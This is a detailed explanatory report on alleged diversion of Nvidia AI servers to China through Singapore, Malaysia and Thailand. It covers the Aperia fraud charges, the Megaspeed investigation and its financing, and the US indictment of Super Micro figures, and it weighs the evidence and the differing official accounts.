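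The average transaction was for about 22 servers, enough for a small AI cluster. Dividing the US$390 million figure from March 2025 by 917 servers gives about US$425,000 per server, but this price is not reliable because prosecutors have not said that the two figures cover the same machines.

### Defendants, penalties and pleas

The table gives the charges as the police and court reports described them up to 13 November 2026.

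| Defendant | Role at the time | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
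| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi | Buyer from Aperia International | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Buyer from Aperia International | 35 of money laundering |

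The maximum penalties for each charge are:

- Fraud by false representation: 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. A company can only receive a fine.
- Money laundering by an individual: 10 years in prison, a fine of S$500,000, or both.
- Money laundering by a company: a fine of S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefits, whichever is greater.
- Fraudulent trading: seven years in prison, a fine of S$15,000, or both.

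Li's two remaining charges carry shorter terms, of up to two years and up to 12 months. For Superphi and NJ Global Financial, the most important penalty could be a fine of up to twice the value of the alleged benefits, which are the servers themselves. If the court values the servers at their market price, the fines could be double that amount.

Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived", according to Gao's *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*. The court raised his bail by S$450,000 the same day. Woon, Lim and Li had not yet said how they would plead. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing.

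Wei's lawyers, who also spoke for the three Aperia companies, said their clients would contest every charge. They described the purchases as commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere that had to comply with several countries' rules, and asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux". US rules did change during the period, with the October 2023 revision taking effect that November. But the lawyers did not explain how uncertainty over export rules would affect whether a statement about the end user was true.

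Wei and the Aperia companies had a pre-trial conference scheduled for 14 August 2026. The next date reported for the newest defendants, Shi and his two companies, is 4 January 2027.

### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Unilateral controls are those a country adopts on its own, such as the US controls on advanced chips. A Singapore company that sends an H100 server to China without a US licence may be breaking US law, but Singapore will not prosecute it for that alone.

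However, the ministry added that it expects companies in Singapore to take foreign export controls into account in their international business, and that it does not condone the use of fraud or dishonest practices to get round them. Singapore can punish such fraud or dishonesty as a crime, but not a company's failure to take foreign controls into account.

Shanmugam described fraud as a false statement that induces someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a distributor in Singapore orders ten servers from Dell for a company in Shanghai. Dell would probably refuse the order if it knew this, because the sale has no US licence. If the distributor names itself as the end user, and Dell ships the servers because it believes this, the distributor may have committed fraud under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. Under Shanmugam's definition, it does not matter that the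 distributor paid Dell in full.

US export controls therefore affect the Singapore case indirectly, by giving suppliers a reason to ask who the end user is and to consider the answer when deciding whether to sell. The prosecution has to prove that the accused dishonestly told a supplier something false about the end user. It does not have to prove that anyone broke the export controls, that the servers reached China, or even that they left Malaysia. If Aperia's officers knew that another company would use the servers, the statement was false wherever that company was.

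This makes the case easier to prove in one respect, since the most important events took place in Singapore, where evidence is far easier to obtain than it would be from a data centre in China. The accused worked in Singapore, the alleged victim in Lim's first charge was a Singapore branch, and Aperia International sold the 917 servers to other Singapore companies.

The prosecution may still need help from abroad, because the suppliers know best what they were told and why it mattered. In its account of the Megaspeed investigation in November 2026, the ministry complained that Super Micro had given Singapore's police only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities had produced little. Super Micro is one of the alleged victims in the Aperia case, but it is unclear how far the same problem affects that case.

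A conviction would confirm that Aperia's officers lied to suppliers, which would be good evidence that buyers in Singapore could get past the suppliers' checks. But because of the charge prosecutors chose, neither a conviction nor an acquittal would by itself show whether chips reached China.

### Where the servers went

The public record of the route ends in Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that there was some basis for assuming the servers had gone elsewhere from there, but he declined to speculate. Malaysian authorities opened their own inquiry into whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to VOI's *Three Men Accused Of Dell And Super Micro In Server Fraud Cases*. The police statements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 do not name a final destination or contain the words "Nvidia" or "China".

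At least three outcomes fit the allegations. Someone may have re-exported the servers from Malaysia to China. The servers may have stayed in a Malaysian data centre that rented them to customers abroad, possibly including Chinese ones. Or a Malaysian company may have bought them for its own use. Different batches could also have had different outcomes, since the case covers at least three suppliers and more than a year of purchases.

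The alleged lie is some evidence for the first outcome. Sales to ordinary Malaysian companies needed no US licence at the time, so there was little legal reason to hide such a customer. A Chinese buyer or its Malaysian subsidiary would have had a strong reason to keep its name out of the paperwork. But a reseller can also have commercial motives. AI servers were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and a distributor might have claimed to be the end user because it feared that a supplier would serve resellers last or sell directly to its customer.

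### The reported link to DeepSeek

Many reports have connected the case with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones for what the company said was a fraction of the cost, and US technology shares lost about US$1 trillion in value. Bloomberg then reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also suggested that the company had evaded export controls.

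The Singapore raids followed about a month later, and Singapore media linked the two. At the 3 March press conference, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any of the chips had gone to China, and in particular to DeepSeek. Shanmugam answered that the authorities would share such information at an appropriate time if they had it, and that they knew the servers had gone to Malaysia.

News coverage has continued to link the case to DeepSeek. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reported in November that the case came to light after the US investigation of DeepSeek. That sequence is correct, but the Singapore government has consistently said that its investigation began with the anonymous tip, not a foreign request.

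Aperia's alleged false statements began in November 2023, and its sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial began in May 2024, so some of the servers could have reached DeepSeek before it released R1. The same is true of any other AI servers shipped to the region in those months. As of mid-November 2026, neither the police nor prosecutors have publicly named DeepSeek as a recipient, and the link remains unproved.

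## Megaspeed: a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia

Megaspeed International, run from an office in Singapore, rents out computing power on servers in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to press reports, it became South-East Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware within three years of its founding. Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating it in February 2025, the month of the Aperia raids. In mid-November 2026, Singapore and the United States were both still investigating, and neither had announced charges. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

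Reports about Megaspeed often mix up three claims, which have different legal consequences:

- Someone sent its chips on from Malaysia to China. This would have required a US licence, whoever owned the company.
- Chinese customers used the chips over a network while the hardware stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. US export rules generally did not restrict this before November 2026.
- Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. If so, its suppliers had needed a licence for every controlled chip since November 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia.

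### The split from 7Road

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company that also had a cloud business. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

About five months after the first broad US chip controls of October 2022, 7Road sold the subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident also known as Alice Huang. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes this sale and the next. In November 2023 Huang Le Ltd sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia gives to companies that rent out computing power on its hardware.

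Huang was a director and the managing director from March to November 2023, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). Before that, she was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. A biography from a former employer describes her as a former reporter for Chinese state television and a private banker, but The New York Times could not confirm either job.

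The November 2023 sale replaced an owner from Hong Kong with one from Singapore just as the US head-office requirement took effect. The owner's location now mattered because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. BIS had published the requirement in October, so the parties had time to react. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the requirement prompted the sale.

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, it had imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times that amount.

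### What the purchase figures count

The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $2 billion. It counted more than 200 shipments between June 2024 and June 2025 in Malaysian customs records from ImportGenius, a trade data platform. The importer was Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in early 2024. Speedmatrix received about $1 billion of hardware in the first three months and roughly another billion in the next nine. The total was less than 2% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales, but very large for a newcomer.

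Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The imports included about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwell chips. That averages about $34,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the server. At eight GPUs per server, they would fill 17,000 servers, compared with the 917 in the latest Aperia charges.

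C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, gives the same $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025. It cites Bloomberg and The New York Times when it calls Megaspeed the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, so its total probably comes from Bloomberg. The earlier starting year should make little difference, since the shipments The New York Times traced began in June 2024.

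Bloomberg's total is more than twice that of The New York Times, and its later cut-off date does not explain the difference. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of the Bloomberg investigation. If "most" refers to value, Megaspeed bought more than $2.3 billion of hardware in those six weeks. The New York Times counted only about $1 billion for the nine months that included those weeks. Either much of the hardware went to Indonesia, or one of the two trade databases omits some shipments or includes some twice.

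*Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, an account of a report by the investment firm Culper Research, attributes $4.6 billion of imports between 2024 and 2026 to Speedmatrix alone. That figure would point to gaps in the newspaper's data rather than a large Indonesian share. But Culper stood to profit from its bet that Nvidia's share price would fall.

The largest figure is $13.3 billion, which Reuters published on 1 December 2026 after reviewing Megaspeed's internal records. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried the story, it covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025, so it is not a total of hardware purchases. About $300 million of it is for cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Such a sum can count the same machines several times: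 when a customer pays a deposit, when Megaspeed orders the servers, and when one subsidiary rents them to another. The $16.7 billion in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) is the same amount in Singapore dollars, not a fourth estimate.

Bloomberg's $4.6 billion is the best published figure for the hardware Megaspeed received. But the figure is based on customs values, which the importer declares, and nobody outside the company has checked them against a full count of the machines.

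### The American subsidiary of a Chinese server maker

Megaspeed bought most of these chips inside finished servers. The main seller in the Malaysian records was Aivres Systems, a server maker in San Jose, California. Aivres is the US subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese technology company, according to the corporate data firm WireScreen, which The New York Times consulted.

In 2023 the United States put Inspur on the Entity List, accusing it of acquiring American technology to build supercomputers for the Chinese military. Nvidia and other suppliers need a licence to sell US technology to companies and organisations on the list. But Aivres is based in California and records its sales as a US company, and legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered the newspaper's questions.

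A record from 27 June 2024 describes a $25.4 million shipment of servers containing H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The H800 is an unusual chip for a Malaysian customer because Nvidia made it for the Chinese market. The October 2023 controls had largely closed that market, so Aivres may have been selling leftover stock elsewhere. Alternatively, Megaspeed may have wanted the H800 for a Chinese client that already used it.

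Culper traced about $4.0 billion, or 87%, of Speedmatrix's $4.6 billion in imports to Aivres. It also gave a different account of the ownership, in which a Chinese state company on the Entity List owns one-third of Aivres's parent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Reuters later found an order for $804 million of GB300 systems, a recent type of Blackwell hardware, from a supplier linked to Inspur.

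Aivres was not the only such customer. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported that Nvidia sells advanced chips to two companies in California with Chinese parents, and that one of the companies changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent.

These sales also make Nvidia's 99% figure for American customers in its Singapore revenue less reassuring, because a Chinese company's American subsidiary could count as a customer based in the United States. Nvidia has not published how it classified Aivres or whether any of Aivres's invoices went to Singapore.

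### Whether the chips went on to China

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a data centre that Megaspeed used in Sedenak Tech Park, in Johor. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that some of the Nvidia hardware was still in boxes. Boxed servers worry inspectors because a smuggler can show them to an official and then ship them away, but they are also common at data centres waiting for power, cooling or floor space. The same people said US officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but lacked conclusive evidence.

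Bloomberg found a more serious discrepancy a year later. Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs on their visits to Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received. If more than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwell chips, more than 60,000 of them were elsewhere.

An Nvidia official told Bloomberg the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres.

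The dates of the purchases could innocently explain a large stock in storage. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to impose a licence requirement on Malaysia on 15 May 2025, so a cloud company that expected it to take effect had good reason to buy early, even if its data centres were not ready. But by December 2025 most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for more than six months. New AI chips lose value quickly, and storing tens of thousands of them for that long is expensive.

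Bloomberg also obtained a Mandarin presentation that Megaspeed had circulated to investors in 2024. In it, the company said it had built the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia Cloud Partner in "a specific area", which it did not name. Reporters then found a Chinese company that used the same branding and claimed to have staff in South-East Asia. It was advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements could mean that Megaspeed's hardware was in Shanghai, or that engineers there were managing servers in Malaysia remotely, as cloud companies often do.

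Neither newspaper found a shipment from Megaspeed to China. Malaysia's trade ministry told Bloomberg that there was no clear evidence of violations so far and that it would welcome credible information. C4ADS used Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership and discussed it separately from 50 shipments it had traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The published evidence supports investigating the missing hardware but does not establish that it went to China.

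### What Nvidia found on its visits

Nvidia's public statements about this customer changed little during the last quarter of 2025, although their wording became slightly more cautious:

- In October it told The New York Times that its staff had visited Megaspeed that week and "found no evidence of diversion". It described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud" operating as US rules allowed.
- In mid-November it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be".
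- In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

The word "substantially" could cover thousands of missing chips. If Nvidia had failed to find 5% of 136,000 GPUs, 6,800 would be missing, enough for 850 eight-GPU servers. A visit also shows only where the hardware is on that day. And Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding no diversion, since evidence of it could have exposed the company to penalties and tighter rules.

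The description of Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud" is hard to reconcile with the import records. Megaspeed received about $2 billion of hardware in its first year of shipments, by the lowest estimate, and Morgan Stanley had projected that it would buy up to $3.2 billion more over the following year.

Nvidia also did not mention that it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The US government did not announce this until November 2026. In October 2025 Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months, but did not explain why. A company may block a customer as a precaution during an investigation, so the block is not an admission that chips were missing. Still, readers would have judged Nvidia's statement differently if they had known about the block.

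The block may not have stopped every delivery. According to Bloomberg's data, another batch of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed around November 2025, five months after Nvidia listed the company. Megaspeed bought from server makers, so the batch may have consisted of machines built and sold before June, or it may have come from a supplier that did not follow Nvidia's list.

### Alibaba's use of the servers

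The evidence that Chinese customers used Megaspeed's computing power is much stronger. A human resources manager at the company's Singapore office told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed leased Nvidia hardware at many of its sites to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Nvidia did not deny that Megaspeed had such customers, but argued that US rules permitted the service.

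Alibaba also appears to have helped finance the business. In October 2025 The New York Times could not find out where Megaspeed's billions had come from. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) then connected the two companies through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The article cites Megaspeed's financial statements for 2024, which list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

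Records that Reuters reviewed show that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, paid refundable deposits of $3.6 billion, as Stanciuc reported. Other agreements with Apex covered Blackwell systems and computing capacity until 2028.

A customer may pay a deposit to reserve scarce computing power, and the supplier may use the money to buy the servers. American AI companies make similar long-term commitments to cloud firms. But the deposits Megaspeed received equal more than three-quarters of the value of all the hardware Bloomberg counted. If Megaspeed spent them on servers for Alibaba, a Chinese company paid for much of the hardware in advance and had a claim on its use for years, while a company registered in Singapore legally owned it.

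That arrangement comes close to buying the servers, but it is legally different. Megaspeed could have remained the owner and operator throughout, and paying early does not make a large customer its parent company. A prosecutor would need to know who could decide where the machines went and who else could use them, and the amounts alone do not show this.

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had also co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). Alibaba's role in founding the laboratory is not evidence that the laboratory used Megaspeed's servers.

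### Who controlled Megaspeed

Nvidia's compliance team examined Megaspeed and concluded that it was wholly owned and operated by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. This appears to be correct on paper, since Tan's shell company is registered in Singapore. Nvidia officials added that Megaspeed had not raised any red flags.

Reporters had trouble finding the owner. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, followed the address of Tan's company, Monster Investment, to a co-working space in western Singapore, where a receptionist could not find it among the members. The New York Times, which calls him James Tan, traced the shell company to an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him. Business records and his social media account placed him in Shanghai.

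Megaspeed's human resources manager said that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited Singapore, and that Tan was never in the office. The newspaper found two employees there on a weekday. In Malaysia, Speedmatrix's registered address was a dilapidated shopfront with a construction company's sign. Its actual office was in a shopping mall in Johor, where an administrator told a reporter that she had no contact with her bosses. Small offices are not unusual for a company whose main assets are in other firms' data centres. Where the directors are based matters more, because it bears on where the company really has its head office.

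On paper, Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023, the month her company sold Megaspeed. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed when it came under investigation in 2025. The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. If she still controlled Megaspeed after the sale, the sale may have changed less than the ownership records suggest.

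C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that there were "many red flags" and that it was hard to see how Nvidia could justify the risk.

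To show that suppliers needed a licence, investigators would have to establish that Megaspeed's real head office, or that of its real ultimate parent, was in China. Past investment in 7Road, Huang's career or Alibaba's business would not by itself make Megaspeed Chinese after the split. The facts about the directors and Huang's role suggest a head office in China, but no authority has publicly made such a finding.

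### The American and Singaporean accounts

Singapore published its account on 12 November 2026. Four days later, the US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement. They said they do not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to address inaccurate information. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) describes the statement's contents.

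| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs begin their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents carry out an end-use check with Singaporean officers and interview Huang | On 24 June BIS carries out a voluntary check. Police interview Huang the same day and impound her passport |
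| July 2025 onwards | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation after the check | Officials ask for US help with Super Micro on 7 July, and repeatedly from September |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang, warn her and bar her from returning |
| November 2026 | The criminal investigation continues | The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues |

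The accounts agree that the June check took place but differ on what Singapore knew before it. The ministry said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed or Huang from the check. The New York Times had reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that US officials shared their concerns about Megaspeed with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia after the September 2024 visit. One of these versions must be wrong or incomplete. For example, US officials might have raised the matter with a different Singaporean agency.

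Singapore's investigation is also narrower than the American one. It concerns whether companies made false declarations about servers they had bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than declared. They needed records from the countries at both ends of the route, especially Super Micro's.

According to the ministry, police and prosecutors raised Super Micro's limited cooperation at a meeting with US authorities on 7 July 2025. From September the police repeated their request for help several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, with little result by 12 November 2026. US prosecutors may have had reasons to withhold material their own criminal case depended on, but the joint statement appeared only after Singapore complained publicly. On 16 November Singapore said the two governments had agreed to continue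 discussing Megaspeed.

In February 2026 the police, after consulting prosecutors, found "insufficient evidence" that Huang had committed offences relating to the possible false declarations. Koh linked this finding to the limited information from the United States and other countries. The finding does not clear her, and it has little bearing on the servers from Aivres, because the June 2024 shipment went straight from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and may not have required a declaration in Singapore.

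Huang received a stern warning, an alternative to prosecution in Singapore, over the inaccurate information about her role. The police returned her passport on 26 February 2026, eight months after taking it. She left the same day and may not come back. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since February 2025, which will make it harder to question or charge them.

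### The dispute over a pause in the US inquiry

In early November 2026 The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stalled after Nvidia intervened. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official who later testified about H200 sales. This summary comes from 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that compares the press accounts with the government's.

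The joint statement describes the Justice Department's leading role as simply the next step after the June check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce did pause its inquiry, but at the Justice Department's request.

These accounts are partly compatible. An agency often suspends its own inquiry when prosecutors open a criminal case, to avoid interfering with it, so Commerce could have paused while the investigation as a whole went on. Whether Nvidia's call influenced that decision remains in dispute, and the sequence of events in the joint statement does not settle it.

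On 13 October 2025, four days after The New York Times published its investigation, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, asked the commerce secretary to investigate Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had already been investigating it for about a year. The letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) called the matter "yet another case of diversion", a stronger claim than the newspaper's evidence supported. In November 2026 Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

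### Jensen Huang's resignation and the US blacklisting

In late October 2026, news organisations began to report that US officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, and that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. On 8 November, Nvidia announced an inquiry into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. The company said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or US national security had been compromised, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Reuters could not verify the espionage reports. Two of its sources said Alice Huang was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

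On 15 November, Megaspeed told CNBC that the assertions in the press were "not supported by verifiable evidence", and that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and had no role in the company (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026). It had hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports. It described its business as legitimate and lawful, and had earlier said that it complied with US export controls.

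The next day, US agencies promised to use "the full extent of the law" against any criminal conduct by Megaspeed (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). A week later, the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List (Revell, 23 November 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The Financial Times had earlier reported that the department was delaying the listing.

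American companies, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). The immediate effect on Nvidia's sales is small because Nvidia had blocked the company 17 months earlier. The listing matters more for other suppliers, which had no legal duty to follow Nvidia's internal list. It does not remove the servers Megaspeed already has in Malaysia and Indonesia.

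## The Super Micro indictment and the Southeast Asian buyer

On 8 December 2026, two weeks after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, prosecutors in New York accused a Chinese businessman of helping to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appeared to be the first time US law enforcement had officially linked the company to chip smuggling.

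The accusation extended a case from March 2026, when the same prosecutors charged three men over sales to a different company in South-East Asia. One of them, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California, denies the charges and is awaiting trial. One of the other two has since pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia.

### How the orders allegedly worked

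The three original defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker, whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. It does not name the buyer, a company based in South-East Asia, and calls it "Company-1". Prosecutors describe the route as follows:

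1. Outside brokers had customers in China who wanted servers with restricted Nvidia chips.
2. Liaw and Chang, who worked closely with these brokers, told executives of Company-1 to order the servers from Super Micro as if for their own company.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1 elsewhere in South-East Asia.
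4. Company-1 used a logistics firm to send them on to China.

Super Micro's staff had to approve such orders. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave them false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors from Super Micro and the US Commerce Department about where the servers were.

According to prosecutors, the brokers discussed with the defendants and Company-1 how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence to send the servers to China, but an order could appear in Company-1's name without raising that question.

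The indictment mentions Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which dates the start of the alleged scheme to around 2024. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to around October 2023, the month BIS widened its controls. Both dates could be right if the defendants made their plans in late 2023 and Company-1 began buying the next year.

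### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

The $2.5 billion figure in most reports of this smuggling case is the approximate value of all the servers Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, according to the March statement. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, but they did not give a total. If the allegations are true, the amount diverted could be anywhere from $510 million to the full $2.5 billion.

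The statement does not give the number of servers Company-1 bought. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per GPU, $510 million would buy about 15,000 GPUs and $2.5 billion about 74,000. These estimates are rough because prices vary by chip and customer.

Even the lower figure, which covers a few weeks, is larger than the US$390 million that Singapore's prosecutors gave in March 2025 for more than a year of transactions in the Aperia case.

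Those weeks also coincide with Megaspeed's busiest buying period, just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. But prosecutors may have singled out those weeks simply because they have the best records for them.

### The reported Thai buyer and Alibaba

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified Company-1 as Bangkok-based OBON Corp. and reported that Alibaba was one of several end customers (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). The Justice Department's March statement names neither company.

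OBON is an AI infrastructure firm that has been a public partner of Thailand's National AI Strategy, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026). It has presented itself as a regional provider of cloud services and supercomputing. If Bloomberg is right, this background would have made the orders easier to believe, because a company helping to build a country's AI capacity has an obvious use for thousands of GPUs, unlike a newly founded reseller with no data centre.

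Alibaba told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report or reach OBON for comment. Nvidia told Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly with the rules at every level and that it would continue to work with the government on enforcement.

Another Bangkok company, SiamAI, also issued a denial on 9 May, saying that it had not exported AI servers to China and that it complied with US export and re-export law, according to Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (2026).

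The claim about Alibaba in the Thai case is more serious than the reports that it rented computing power from Megaspeed, because the servers themselves allegedly went to China. But the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from anonymous sources in one news organisation's report, whereas reporters have seen records of Alibaba's payments to Megaspeed.

### The charges involving Megaspeed

In December, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, to the case. He owns several companies, including one that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department, as reported in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

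Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. His companies allegedly placed orders in their own names to hide who the servers were for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Liaw and Chang as his alleged co-conspirators. The superseding indictment replaces an earlier one in the same case and continues the charges against Liaw and Chang.

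Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from the department's announcement and press reports, gives more of the alleged sequence:

- In late February 2025, around the time of the Aperia raids, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed.
- Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks.
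- Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed.
- On about 1 April 2025 Liaw thanked Shao in a text message for "bringing big business".
- In July 2025, a month after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers of a type that Super Micro was just starting to sell.

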